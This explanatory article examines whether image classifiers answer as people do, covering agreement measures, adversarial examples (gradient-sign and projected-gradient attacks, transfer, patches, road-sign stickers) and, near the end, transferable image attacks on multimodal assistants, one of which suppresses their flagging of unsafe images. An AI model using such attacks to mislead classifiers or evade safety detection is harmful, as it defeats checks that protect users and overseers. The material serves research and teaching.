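# Do image classifiers answer as people do? Adversarial attacks, unusual images and the limits of testing

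## What does it mean for a classifier to agree with people?

Image classification means giving a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "dog", "ship" or "bicycle". Many deep neural networks learn to do this from photographs that people have labelled. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* that existing models reach or exceed human accuracy on clear pictures. Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists want to know how closely the networks resemble people in how they classify images. Some use networks as models of human vision. Others are concerned with uses such as medical diagnosis and driving, where an answer that no person would give could do serious harm.

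Output alignment is agreement between a classifier's answers and the answers people give to the same inputs, regardless of how either arrives at them. The definition does not specify which inputs count or whose answers to use, and the same model can look like a success or a failure depending on the researcher's choices.

### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. Images in CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs, are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers per image. The classifier, a neural network, passes these numbers through a stack of layers, each of which combines its inputs using adjustable weights. The last layer produces one score, called a logit, for each possible class. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and the larger ImageNet collection in its usual form has a thousand.

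A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If z_c is the logit for class c, then

p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k),

where the sum runs over all the classes. Logits of 5, 3 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "truck" become probabilities of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability, here "cat". The probabilities always add up to one, so an ordinary classifier has to spread its whole confidence over the classes on the list, even when the picture shows none of them.

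Each training image has a label, usually the one most human labellers chose or the one the makers of the collection assigned. Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights so that the network gives that label a higher probability. Researchers then measure the network's accuracy on a held-out test set, which consists of labelled images from the same source that were not used in training. A good score shows that the network has learned something that carries over to new images of the same kind.

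In use, a classifier may be given images that differ from those it was trained on, which is called distribution shift. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, use a narrow version in which the probability of a given image, P(X), changes but the right label for each image, P(Y|X), does not. For example, a dog behind a grid of coloured stickers should still be labelled a dog. Whether an image counts as shifted depends on the training data, and they point out that blurred or noisy pictures, long a standard test of shift, are no longer unusual for models trained on hundreds of millions of images from the web.

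Shift is harder to define for people, since nobody has a list of everything a person has ever seen. Xu, Dickens and colleagues therefore define it by its effect on human accuracy. They take accuracy on a set of distorted images, subtract accuracy on undistorted ones, and divide by the spread of the undistorted scores (after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent). The distortions they studied fell into four groups by this measure. In the most extreme group, people did no better than guessing, so those images are poorly suited to testing whether a classifier agrees with people.

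### An average claim and a universal claim

Here, f(x) is the label the model gives to image x, and h(x) is the answer people give. The claim that a classifier "agrees with people" may mean two things.

The average claim is that f(x) = h(x) with high probability, say 99 per cent, for an image x drawn at random from a distribution D. D describes a source of images and how often each kind turns up. The universal claim is that f(x) = h(x) for every x in U, the set of unambiguous inputs. An input is unambiguous if nearly all people, given time to look, give the same answer.

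A test set supplies evidence for the average claim. Suppose a model and people agree on 9,900 of 10,000 test images. If even one of the other 100 is a picture that anybody would name at once, the universal claim is false. If all 100 are murky shots that people would disagree about, the universal claim holds for the images in the test, but the test doesn't establish it for any others. There are 256 to the power 3,072 possible CIFAR-sized images, a number with about 7,400 digits. Nearly all of them are static, but the recognisable ones still vastly outnumber the images in any test set.

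Even a very high average agreement on D does not show that a model agrees with people on every clear picture. Suppose a model agrees with people on 99 or even 100 per cent of D, and is then changed only to answer "ship" to one clear picture of a horse that D would practically never produce. Its average would not measurably change, but it would no longer agree with people on every clear picture. Attackers look for pictures like this when they build adversarial examples, which are inputs made or altered on purpose so that a model errs.

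A low average does not refute the universal claim, just as a high one does not establish it, though people notice this less often. A model could match the shared human answer on every unambiguous image and still agree with a particular observer on fewer than 99 per cent of images from D, if more than one in a hundred is ambiguous and the model's answers to those differ from the observer's. To judge the claim, one has to check which images they disagree on.

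### Whose answers, and to what question

All of this treats h as if people had a single answer, which is nearly true for some images. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, a data set that shows how people's answers to each image are distributed. It contains 511,400 judgements of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images from 2,571 online participants, or about 51 per image. Participants clicked one of ten labels arranged around each picture, with no time limit, and an obvious picture every twenty trials checked that they were still paying attention. The images' low resolution was part of their appeal, because people make so few errors on sharp photographs with clearly separate categories that a modest number of answers reveals little about where they hesitate.

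A researcher can build h from data like these in several ways. Suppose 30 of 51 people call an image a cat, 15 a dog and 6 a frog. One option is to use the answer of a single person drawn from the group, which could be any of the three. Another is to use the majority answer, "cat", but then a model that answers "cat" gets full credit although 21 of the 51 people disagreed with it. A third is to keep the whole distribution, 59 per cent cat, 29 per cent dog and 12 per cent frog, and compare the model's probabilities with it. Peterson and colleagues favour the distribution because, as they argue, training on the majority label alone is best only if every other label has zero probability for that image, which is plainly untrue for many images. They show images on which their best conventionally trained network has the same top choice as the crowd but is far too confident, not confident enough,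 or wrong about the runner-up, and accuracy does not measure these differences.

Viewing time also changes h. Most observers saw each image for 200 milliseconds in the experiments analysed in *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020). Li and colleagues allowed 2.5 seconds, and the *CIFAR-10H* participants could take as long as they liked. Human vision keeps processing an image after the first glance, and Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) warn in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* that a network without such repeated processing may look similar to people who have little time and dissimilar to people who have plenty. This is why the definition of U specifies time to look. A model that makes the same mistakes as people who see an image for 200 milliseconds has matched real human behaviour, but it would still be wrong on U.

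Measured agreement also depends on the answer options. People cannot sensibly choose among ImageNet's thousand classes, over a hundred of which are dog breeds, so Geirhos and colleagues used data in which observers picked from 16 everyday categories. To compare a network with them, they averaged its probabilities over the ImageNet classes within each category. A network that mistakes one terrier for another is therefore counted as correct, although it would be wrong under the original classes. In a forced-choice test, people must pick a category even when they can make out nothing, and the recorded responses don't distinguish these guesses from confident answers.

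One remedy is to let people say that an image is ambiguous. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposes a contest with a deliberately easy task, telling birds from bicycles. The organisers had several people label each image as a bird, a bicycle, or "ambiguous / not obvious", and kept only the images that everyone labelled a bird or everyone labelled a bicycle. These images are a usable approximation to U for a two-class task. The organisers meant the question to make sense for any image, including ones nobody has yet made.

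Unanimity becomes a stricter test as more people are asked. If 90 per cent of the population would call an image a bird, there is a 59 per cent chance that five labellers will all do so, and less than a 1 per cent chance that fifty-one will. U therefore has no sharp boundary, and where a study draws it depends partly on the budget. The exact boundary matters less for the images that most challenge the universal claim, because they fall well inside any reasonable one.

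### Images that mean nothing to people

Classifiers label some images with great confidence even though those images lie well outside the usual range of images. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced the best-known examples in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They started from random images and ran an evolutionary search. At each step, the program changed an image slightly and kept the new version if the network gave it a higher probability for some class than it had given any earlier image. No person took part in the selection, so nothing pushed the images towards looking like recognisable objects.

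The search encoded images in two ways. One changed pixels independently and produced images like television static. The other used a small function to compute each pixel's colour from its position, which produced regular patterns of stripes, blobs and repeated motifs. Both methods quickly produced pictures that look nothing like digits but that a network trained to read handwritten digits classified with 99.99 per cent confidence. The ImageNet classifier AlexNet was harder to fool with static. Its median confidence was only about 22 per cent after 20,000 rounds, though for 45 of the thousand classes the search did find static that AlexNet labelled with at least 99 per cent confidence. Patterned images fooled AlexNet more easily, with a median confidence of 88 per cent after 5,000 rounds.

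Nguyen and colleagues describe these pictures as unrecognisable, but add that someone who already knows the label can often see where it came from. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. The value of h again depends on the question, because a person asked to name the picture would not say "baseball" but might well choose it if asked which of a few labels fits best.

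Such images do not bear on the universal claim of output alignment as stated, because people have no shared answer, "baseball" or any other, for the model to contradict. If the list of answers includes "none of these", however, people may well agree on that, which would put the images in U. An ordinary softmax classifier cannot give that answer, and this is part of the problem. Nguyen and colleagues tried adding it by putting the fooling images into an extra class and retraining the digit network. The new network learned to recognise the old fooling images, but the search still found new ones that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining.

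### Agreement, accuracy and what happens inside

Accuracy measures how well a model's answers match the recorded labels, while output alignment measures how well they match people's answers. The two differ when people err, which happens fairly often on distorted images, and a model can then gain accuracy by disagreeing with people. Li and colleagues report that the best models now match or beat the accuracy of the best human observers on their heavily distorted pictures. This doesn't establish whether those models make human mistakes on the images they still get wrong.

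Accuracy only loosely constrains agreement. If a person and a model are each right on 90 per cent of the images, their agreement can range from 80 per cent, if they never err on the same image, to 100 per cent, if they make identical errors. If each is right on 50 per cent, agreement can range from zero to 100 per cent.

Representational alignment is similarity between the internal representations of a model and those of people, for example between the activity in a network's layers and brain recordings or judgements of similarity. Muttenthaler and colleagues, who survey the work on it, conclude that it is neither sufficient nor necessary for aligned outputs. We can see that it is not sufficient by swapping a network's last-layer weights for "cat" and "dog". Everything before the final scores stays the same, but the network now answers "dog" where it would have answered "cat", and vice versa.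 Geirhos and colleagues illustrate why it is not necessary with two sorting programs, Quicksort and Mergesort, which return the same sorted list for every input by quite different procedures.

In practice, what a system represents constrains what it can easily learn to output, and Muttenthaler and colleagues recommend representational measures for tracing the likely cause of a disagreement. In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024) found that measures based on errors alone correlate well with measures of internal similarity. But a correlation across models does not justify inferring one kind of similarity from the other in any single model, and evidence that a network's layers resemble the visual cortex does not show how the network will classify a particular picture.

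### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of images on which the model and the person give the same label. The claim that classifiers agree with people on average refers to this measure. Raw agreement doesn't account for how much agreement to expect by chance, and it treats all disagreements alike.

A model's agreement with people should also be judged against how well people agree among themselves. The human noise ceiling is how well one person's answers can be predicted from other people's. Suppose 80 per cent of people call an image a cat and 20 per cent a dog. Two people picked at random give the same answer 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Always guessing the majority answer matches a random person 80 per cent of the time, and no method of guessing does better, so the ceiling for this image is 80 per cent. A model that scores 75 per cent agrees with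 people more often than they agree with each other, but is still below the ceiling. Studies often use agreement between pairs of people as the upper bound, as Xu, Dickens and colleagues do. This is a sensible benchmark, but exceeding it doesn't mean that a model is more humanlike than people are.

To compare a model's probabilities with the whole spread of human answers, Peterson and colleagues use cross-entropy. For a single image it is

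−Σ_c p_hum(c) · log p_model(c),

where p_hum(c) is the share of people who chose class c, and the score for a model is the average over images. Lower is better. For the 80/20 image, a model with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 gets 0.50, the lowest value possible. A model with 0.99 for "cat" and 0.01 for "dog" gets 0.93. One that has 0.80 for "cat" but puts 0.19 on "truck" and only 0.01 on "dog" gets 1.10. All three answer "cat", so accuracy cannot separate them.

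*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) puts the human ceiling for this score on *CIFAR-10H* at 0.55 nats (the unit that comes with natural logarithms), which is the cross-entropy between separate groups of observers. But PyramidNet, one of the networks in the 2019 study, scored 0.54 after training on ordinary labels alone and 0.28 after further training on the human spreads. Taken literally, these scores mean that a network had passed the human limit by a wide margin years earlier. The gap probably arises because a limited group of people is a noisy predictor. If nobody in one group says "frog" and somebody in the other does, the logarithm makes the score very bad, while a network avoids that penalty because it gives every label some probability. The estimate therefore shows how well one small group of people predicts another, and the true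 limit is lower.

The remaining measures look at errors, on the reasoning that two observers who find the same images hard have more in common than two who merely score the same. Geirhos and colleagues proposed error consistency for this. It adapts Cohen's kappa, an old statistic for agreement between raters, and it ignores which label an observer gave and records only whether the answer was right or wrong. Observed agreement is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is what two independent observers with the same accuracies would reach by chance. If the accuracies are p₁ and p₂, it equals p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Then

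κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

A value of 1 means that the errors fall on exactly the same images, 0 means that they overlap as much as expected by chance, and negative values mean that they overlap less than that.

Take 1,000 images on which a person and a model each make 100 errors, 40 of them on the same images.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 840 | 60 | 900 |
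| Person wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Observed agreement is (840 + 40) / 1,000 = 0.88. Expected agreement, the level independent observers would reach, is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Observed agreement is only 0.06 higher, so κ = 0.06 / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33.

If both accuracies stay at 90 per cent, κ can still vary with how many errors the person and the model share. For example, if the person fails on dim pictures and the model on odd camera angles, and the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated, about 10 of each observer's 100 errors will fall on the same images by chance. Both are then right on 810 images and both wrong on 10, so observed agreement is 0.82 and κ is zero. κ would be −0.11 if they shared no errors and 1 if they shared all 100. Geirhos and colleagues found that κ between networks and people was close to zero on some kinds of image, such as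 line drawings.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two observers are equally accurate, κ equals the share of responses that one would have to copy from the other, responding independently the rest of the time, to produce the result. The κ of 0.33 in the example therefore means that the model behaves as if it copied the person's success or failure on a third of the images.

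κ may not equal the copied share when the person and the model differ in accuracy. If the person is right 95 per cent of the time and the model 75, κ cannot exceed about 0.27, even if the model gets every image wrong that the person gets wrong. This cap accounts for some of the difference between humans and models in published comparisons, since people tend to be closer to one another in accuracy than to the models. Klein and colleagues recommend choosing images that people get right about half the time, because κ then equals the copied share whatever the model's accuracy. κ is also noisy: in their simulations, the 95 per cent confidence interval still spans 0.2 at 400 images, roughly the size of the human–machine difference reported in earlier work. Most studies had given no interval.

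Error consistency also leaves out what the wrong answer was. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues imagine two systems of nearly equal accuracy, one of which calls bears cats while the other calls them books. Their misclassification agreement covers this by applying kappa a second time, to the labels, using only the images that both observers got wrong:

MA = (same-label share − chance share) / (1 − chance share).

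The chance share depends on how often each observer uses each label among those joint errors. Suppose that in the worked example the person and the model chose the same wrong label on 24 of their 40 joint errors, and that chance alone would produce a match on 10 per cent of them. Then MA is (0.60 − 0.10) / 0.90, or about 0.56, and raw agreement is 86.4 per cent. If they had never chosen the same wrong label, raw agreement would be 84 per cent and MA slightly negative, while κ would still be 0.33. However, MA uses only 40 of the 1,000 images, and on easy pictures there may be hardly any joint errors.

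That dependence on errors limits what either measure can reveal about unambiguous inputs. People nearly always give the shared answer on U, and where that answer is also the recorded label, they make almost no mistakes. If only one observer makes no mistakes, κ is zero however many the other makes. If neither makes any, κ is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. A model that got a third of all unambiguous pictures wrong would therefore have the same κ with a faultless person as a model that got one in a thousand wrong. For the universal claim, the useful figure is the cruder count of unambiguous inputs on which the model's answer differs from the one people share. The claim is true only if that count is zero.

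## How can an unnoticeable change to an image alter a classifier's answer?

Clear pictures that people and a good classifier label differently are rare in a test set but easy to make. Changing the pixel values of a correctly classified photograph by amounts too small to see can make a standard network give it a different label, while people still give it the same one.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the name "adversarial examples" for such pictures. Until then, researchers had largely taken for granted that a network which recognises a photograph also recognises any picture nearly identical to it. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by choosing a wrong label l for an image x and searching for the smallest change r that would produce it:

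minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l,

where every pixel value of x + r has to stay between 0 and 1, the darkest and brightest values possible. The size ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Finding the exact minimum is very hard for a deep network, so they settled for an approximate search. It produced a barely visible change for every image they tried, on networks trained on handwritten digits, ImageNet photographs and YouTube frames. In one demonstration, AlexNet labelled a whole series of altered photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps in which an ordinary image file records brightness.

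### The standard attack problem

Researchers now usually fix the size of the change in advance and look for any wrong answer. Let x be an image with n pixel values between 0 and 1, and let y be its correct label. The attacker looks for a change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y, and |δ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel value i,

while x + δ remains a valid image. The number ε is the perturbation budget, and the second condition is often written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which allows each colour value to move up or down by at most eight steps, or about 3 per cent of the full range. In a targeted attack, the first condition becomes f(x + δ) = l for a wrong label l of the attacker's choice.

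These conditions use the label y in place of h(x + δ), the answer people would give to the altered image. This assumes that no change within the budget ε would alter people's answer, which is reasonable for a clear photograph and a small ε but less safe for a picture that people already find ambiguous, or for a large ε.

### The one-step attack

The search that Szegedy and colleagues used was slow. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed a much faster attack, the fast gradient sign method. They also wanted to use it to train networks to resist attacks.

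The method uses the loss J, which also guides training and measures how badly the network does on an image. For a softmax classifier, J is usually −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the network gives to the correct label y. It is near zero when p(y) is near one and grows as p(y) falls. In training, backpropagation calculates how J would respond to a small change in each weight, and training then adjusts the weights to lower J. Backpropagation can also calculate how J would respond to a small change in each pixel value. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixel values to raise J.

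Let g_i be the rate at which J rises with pixel value i. For a small change δ,

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + Σ_i g_i δ_i.

The budget applies to each pixel value separately, so the attacker can choose the best δ_i for each term of the sum without regard to the others. If g_i is positive, the best choice is +ε, and if it is negative, −ε. Either way the term becomes ε|g_i|, the largest value it can have. The whole change is therefore

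δ = ε · sign(g),

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε Σ_i |g_i|. Every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by the full budget, however little it matters on its own. If the budget limited the total size ‖δ‖₂ instead, the best change would be proportional to g, and *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a variant of this kind.

For a linear model with two classes, the method finds exactly the most damaging change possible within the allowed limit. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6 per cent on the original digits to 99 per cent on the altered ones. The attack also worked on a multilayer network trained on all ten digits, which misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

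The budget in these digit experiments was 0.25, a quarter of the full range, and changes of that size are plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues justify it by noting that the digits are almost purely black and white, and that people read the altered ones without difficulty. For output alignment, a change has to leave people's answer the same, but it doesn't have to be invisible.

### Why matched changes add up and random ones cancel

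A linear example shows how changes too small to notice can have a large combined effect. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each has 150,528 values. Suppose a model computes a single score by multiplying each value by a weight and adding up the results:

s = Σ_i w_i x_i.

A positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "dog". Let every weight be either +0.01 or −0.01, and let ε be 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can record.

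To raise the score, the attacker adds 1/255 wherever the weight is positive and subtracts 1/255 wherever it is negative. Each change then contributes 0.01/255, or about 0.00004, in the same direction. Over the whole image, the score moves by

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

Now suppose the signs of the changes are random. Each contribution is the same size as before, but about half of them raise the score and half lower it. The average effect is zero, and the typical effect (the standard deviation) grows with the square root of the number of values:

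√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015.

The two altered images differ from the original by the same amount at every pixel, but one changes the score 388 times as much as the other.

If the model converts its score into a probability with the usual logistic function, a score of 3 gives "cat" a probability of 95.3 per cent. Lowering that score by 5.9 reduces the probability to 5 per cent and changes the answer to "dog", while lowering it by only 0.015 reduces the probability to 95.2 per cent. Random changes would need a budget of about 1.5 to have the same typical effect as the matched ones, which is more than the full range from black to white.

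Attacks can be much more powerful than ordinary noise because an attacker chooses the direction of every change so that the effects add up. The grain in a dim photograph has no particular relation to a classifier's weights, so its effects mostly cancel out. This reasoning doesn't cover blur or fog, which shift many neighbouring pixels together.

The effect also grows with the number of pixel values, n. If the weights have average size m, changing every pixel value by ε, in the direction set by the sign of its weight, moves the score by εmn. With the same weights and ε, the score for a CIFAR-sized image of 3,072 values would move by only 0.12. This does not make small images safe, because a model trained on them may have larger weights.

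In tests on handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues found that changes designed to mislead a network, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced its accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51 per cent. Training a network on noisy images doesn't help much. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one on digits with random changes of ±ε at each pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2 per cent of the images altered by the gradient-sign method, compared with 89.4 per cent for a network trained without the noise.

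A deep network is not linear, and researchers disagree about how far the linear account explains its errors. One reason for doubt is that *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from an image to its altered version crosses many linear regions. Still, even a classifier that only computes a weighted sum of pixels can be vulnerable if there are enough of them.

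### Repeating the step

The one-step attack uses only the gradient at the original image. In a deep network the gradient changes as the pixels change, so a direction that raises the loss at first may stop doing so before the change reaches its allowed size. An iterated attack takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits an early version to Kurakin and colleagues in 2016.

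The usual form is called projected gradient descent. It begins with δ = 0, or with a random change inside the budget, and repeats

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, ε),

where g is the gradient at the current image x + δ and α is the step size. The clipping is the "projection". It brings any value that has gone over the budget back to the limit, and a similar operation keeps the pixels between 0 and 1. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, for instance, a pixel value that moves upward four times in a row reaches the limit. A fifth step upward would take it to 10/255, and clipping returns it to 8/255. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step moves it down to 6/255. The one-step attack cannot make corrections like this. (The procedure as written climbs the loss, despite its name. A targeted attack descends instead, on the loss for the label the attacker wants.)

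Projected gradient descent needs the model's weights because backpropagation uses them. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes it as a typical choice when the attacker has full access to the model. An attacker without that access can send the model many slightly different images and infer from its responses how to change the image, or can build the attack on another model and hope that it also works on this one.

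### Robust accuracy

Accuracy on unaltered test images is often called clean accuracy. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every change within the budget. An image counts as a failure if even one δ within the budget makes the model misclassify it. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because making no change is also within the budget.

Nobody can check every possible change to an image. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can change by up to 8/255, each can take up to 17 levels, and the number of possible images has about 3,780 digits. Researchers therefore run attacks and count the images on which all of them fail. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed on some of those images.

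A single attack can fail for reasons that have little to do with the model's robustness. For example, a network may give the correct label a probability so close to one that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The attacker then can't use the gradient's sign to decide how to change the image, even if a small change would alter the answer. Researchers therefore use suites that combine several attacks. Suppose a model classifies 100 images correctly, and one attack changes its answer on 60 of them and another on 50, with 40 in common. Together they succeed on 70, so robust accuracy on these images is at most 30 per cent. The first attack alone would have given an estimate of 40 per cent, and the second 50. AutoAttack is a widely used suite, and the public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to rank models.

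Networks trained in the ordinary way do extremely badly on this measure. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tested a WideResNet-28-10, a standard 28-layer network, on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy was 94.78 per cent, but its robust accuracy at ε = 8/255, estimated with AutoAttack, was 0 per cent. The estimate is an upper bound, so the true figure must also be zero.

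Both figures describe the same network. It gives the recorded label for about 19 in 20 photographs from its usual source, which supports a claim of average agreement. But almost all of those photographs can be changed, by at most eight steps in any colour value, into images that the network gets wrong. If people still recognise even one of those changed images without hesitation, the universal claim is false for this network.

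### Transfer between models

An altered image that fools one model often fools others, so attackers can target models whose weights are secret. Szegedy and colleagues found that this happens between networks with different numbers of layers, and even between networks trained on separate halves of a data set. They took this as evidence that adversarial examples are not just accidents of a particular training run.

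The error rates in the digit experiments were modest. Images altered to fool a network with two layers of 200 units raised the error of a network with two layers of 100 units to 20.3 per cent. Images altered to fool the smaller network raised the larger one's error to 6.6 per cent. Random noise of a larger average size caused no errors in either network. The search was for the smallest change that fooled the first network, so that change could fail on a second network that drew the line between two digits in a slightly different place. An attacker who only wants to fool the second network can use a larger change.

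The linear example suggests why an attack built for one model can also work on another that only partly resembles it. Suppose a second model also has weights of size 0.01, and 60 per cent of them have the same sign as the first model's. The attack then pushes the second model's score the intended way at 60 per cent of the pixel values and the opposite way at the other 40 per cent. The score moves by about 1.2, a fifth of the 5.9 that an attack built for the second model would produce, but still nearly 80 times the typical effect of random changes. Networks trained on similar photographs to give the same labels are likely to have at least this much in common.

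*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) shows that a single, nearly invisible pattern can make a network misclassify most natural photographs to which it is added, so an attacker doesn't need to search for a new pattern for each picture. The pattern also works on other networks.

### Large changes that leave the object plain

The pixel budget is a convenient stand-in for "people would still give the same answer", but it excludes many changes that wouldn't affect people's answers. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change a value at a sharp edge between black and white from 0 to 1, which is about 32 times a budget of 8/255, though nobody looking at the photograph would care. Rotating a picture of a dog by 20 degrees alters most of its pixel values, many of them by a large amount, but people would still see a dog.

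An attacker can use rotations without gradients or access to the model's weights. They can try every whole degree from −30 to 30, which gives 61 pictures, and keep any that the model gets wrong. The worst result matters for the claim that a classifier always answers as people do, while the model's average accuracy over the 61 pictures is closer to its accuracy in use, since people do take tilted photographs.

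An attacker can instead use a printed patch, which changes a small area of the picture as much as necessary and leaves the rest alone. The patch might be a brightly coloured sticker placed beside the object. People see the object and a sticker. In the linear example, a patch covering 5 per cent of the image contains about 7,500 values. If the attacker can change each value by 0.5 in the direction that helps the attack, the score moves by about 38, over six times as much as it did with the invisible change to the whole image.

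Attacks on road signs apply the same idea with stickers or paint, so that a driver still recognises a stop sign but a classifier gives it another label. Here the attacker controls the object and not the final pixel values, which depend on distance, angle, lighting and the camera. A change that works in only one photograph would be of little use. The usual solution is to simulate many viewing conditions t and choose the pattern p that gives the highest average loss over them:

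maximise E_t [ J(t(x, p), y) ],

where t(x, p) is the picture the camera would take of the object with the pattern on it. The pattern has to stay within a certain area, and often within the colours that a printer can reproduce, but no limit of 8/255 applies.

No simple formula guarantees that people will give the same answer after changes like these. The bird-or-bicycle contest described earlier therefore asked people to label the images, which is slower than checking a pixel budget but measures people's answers much more directly.

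### Large multimodal models

Multimodal models such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini accept pictures along with text and answer in words. They are far larger than the classifiers discussed so far and were trained on much more varied material, but they are also vulnerable to altered images. Jain and colleagues compiled 65 studies of attacks on and weaknesses in multimodal models, and 58 of the studies involved images or video.

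Two papers measured how well attacks built on openly available models transfer to commercial ones. Each attack was meant to make the commercial model describe a chosen target picture instead of the image it was given, such as a street scene instead of a camera. The commercial model described both the altered image and the target picture, and a language model scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted a score above 0.5 as a success, while *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) used a looser threshold of 0.3. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of each paper's proposed attack.

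| Model | Tested by | ε = 8/255 | ε = 12/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Nie and colleagues | 52 | 64 | 77.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Nie and colleagues | 40 | 63 | 81.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite preview | Nie and colleagues | 53 | 67 | 80.9 |
| GPT-5 | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 82 | – | 97 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 46 | – | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | at most 5 | – | 70 |

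The figures from Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy are for a version of the attack that also sends some queries to the target model. Without those queries, the success rates at 16/255 were 93, 81 and 64 per cent. At 4/255, even with queries, the rates fell to 26 per cent for GPT-5, 11 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These targets are demanding, because a description that is wrong but does not resemble the chosen picture counts as a failure. The scores also don't seem to result from an overly lenient judge, since in the tests by Nie and colleagues an older attack with the same budget of 16/255 succeeded only 1 to 2 per cent of the time on the same three models. However, the rates depend heavily on the threshold. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy raised theirs from 0.3 to 0.5, the rates at 16/255 dropped from 97 to 69 per cent for GPT-5, from 85 to 59 for Gemini 3.5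 Flash and from 70 to 31 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The two papers also report different success rates for an earlier method called M-Attack. At the same budget, it succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 42.8 per cent of images in one paper and 9 per cent in the other. The higher figure comes from Nie and colleagues, who used a stricter threshold, so the threshold cannot explain the gap. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since the 95 per cent interval around the lower figure is about 5 to 16 per cent. The papers differed in, among other things, the models used to build the attack. A success rate of this kind therefore depends on the whole experimental set-up as well as the model being attacked.

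Nie and colleagues also tested whether more reasoning before answering protected GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It did not do so reliably, and on GPT-5.5 the attack's success rate rose from 64 per cent with no reasoning to 70 per cent with high effort. When they asked the models to flag unsafe images, the attack cut the detection rate from 76.3 to 9.1 per cent for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7 to 1.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. These two models and Gemini 3.5 Flash are the newest from their three companies that either paper tested. Nie and colleagues warn against treating a result for one version as a measurement of another, so it is still unknown whether later releases are vulnerable.

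People played only a limited part in this evidence. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy had three annotators read 300 of the models' answers and judge whether each matched the target picture. The majority agreed with the automatic score in 93.7 per cent of cases, which is good evidence that the models described the wrong scene. This agreement doesn't show how people would describe the altered images. For that, the main results in both papers rely on measures of pixel distortion.

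That gap matters more here than for CIFAR-10, because 16/255 is twice the usual budget and some of the changes may be visible. In examples that Nie and colleagues show, a few models called the altered picture surreal, distorted or a composite of two scenes. Most people would probably still name the original object, in which case the models' answers simply differ from theirs. But if the change leaves a faint outline of the target picture, some people might mention that too, and finding out how many would require a test with human observers.

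## How do classifiers and people differ on unusual photographs and distorted images?

Classifiers also make mistakes on unaltered photographs, such as those of an animal in an unusual place. The best-known collection of such photographs is ImageNet-A, which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. It contains 7,500 photographs that ResNet-50, a widely used network, got wrong, although people can usually tell what they show.

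### Choosing photographs that a network gets wrong

Hendrycks and colleagues chose 200 of ImageNet's thousand classes so that confusing any two would be a glaring error. They argue that mistaking a Persian cat for a candle reveals a far more serious fault in a classifier than mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They then downloaded photographs of each class from sources such as Flickr and iNaturalist, a site where users post and label pictures of wildlife.

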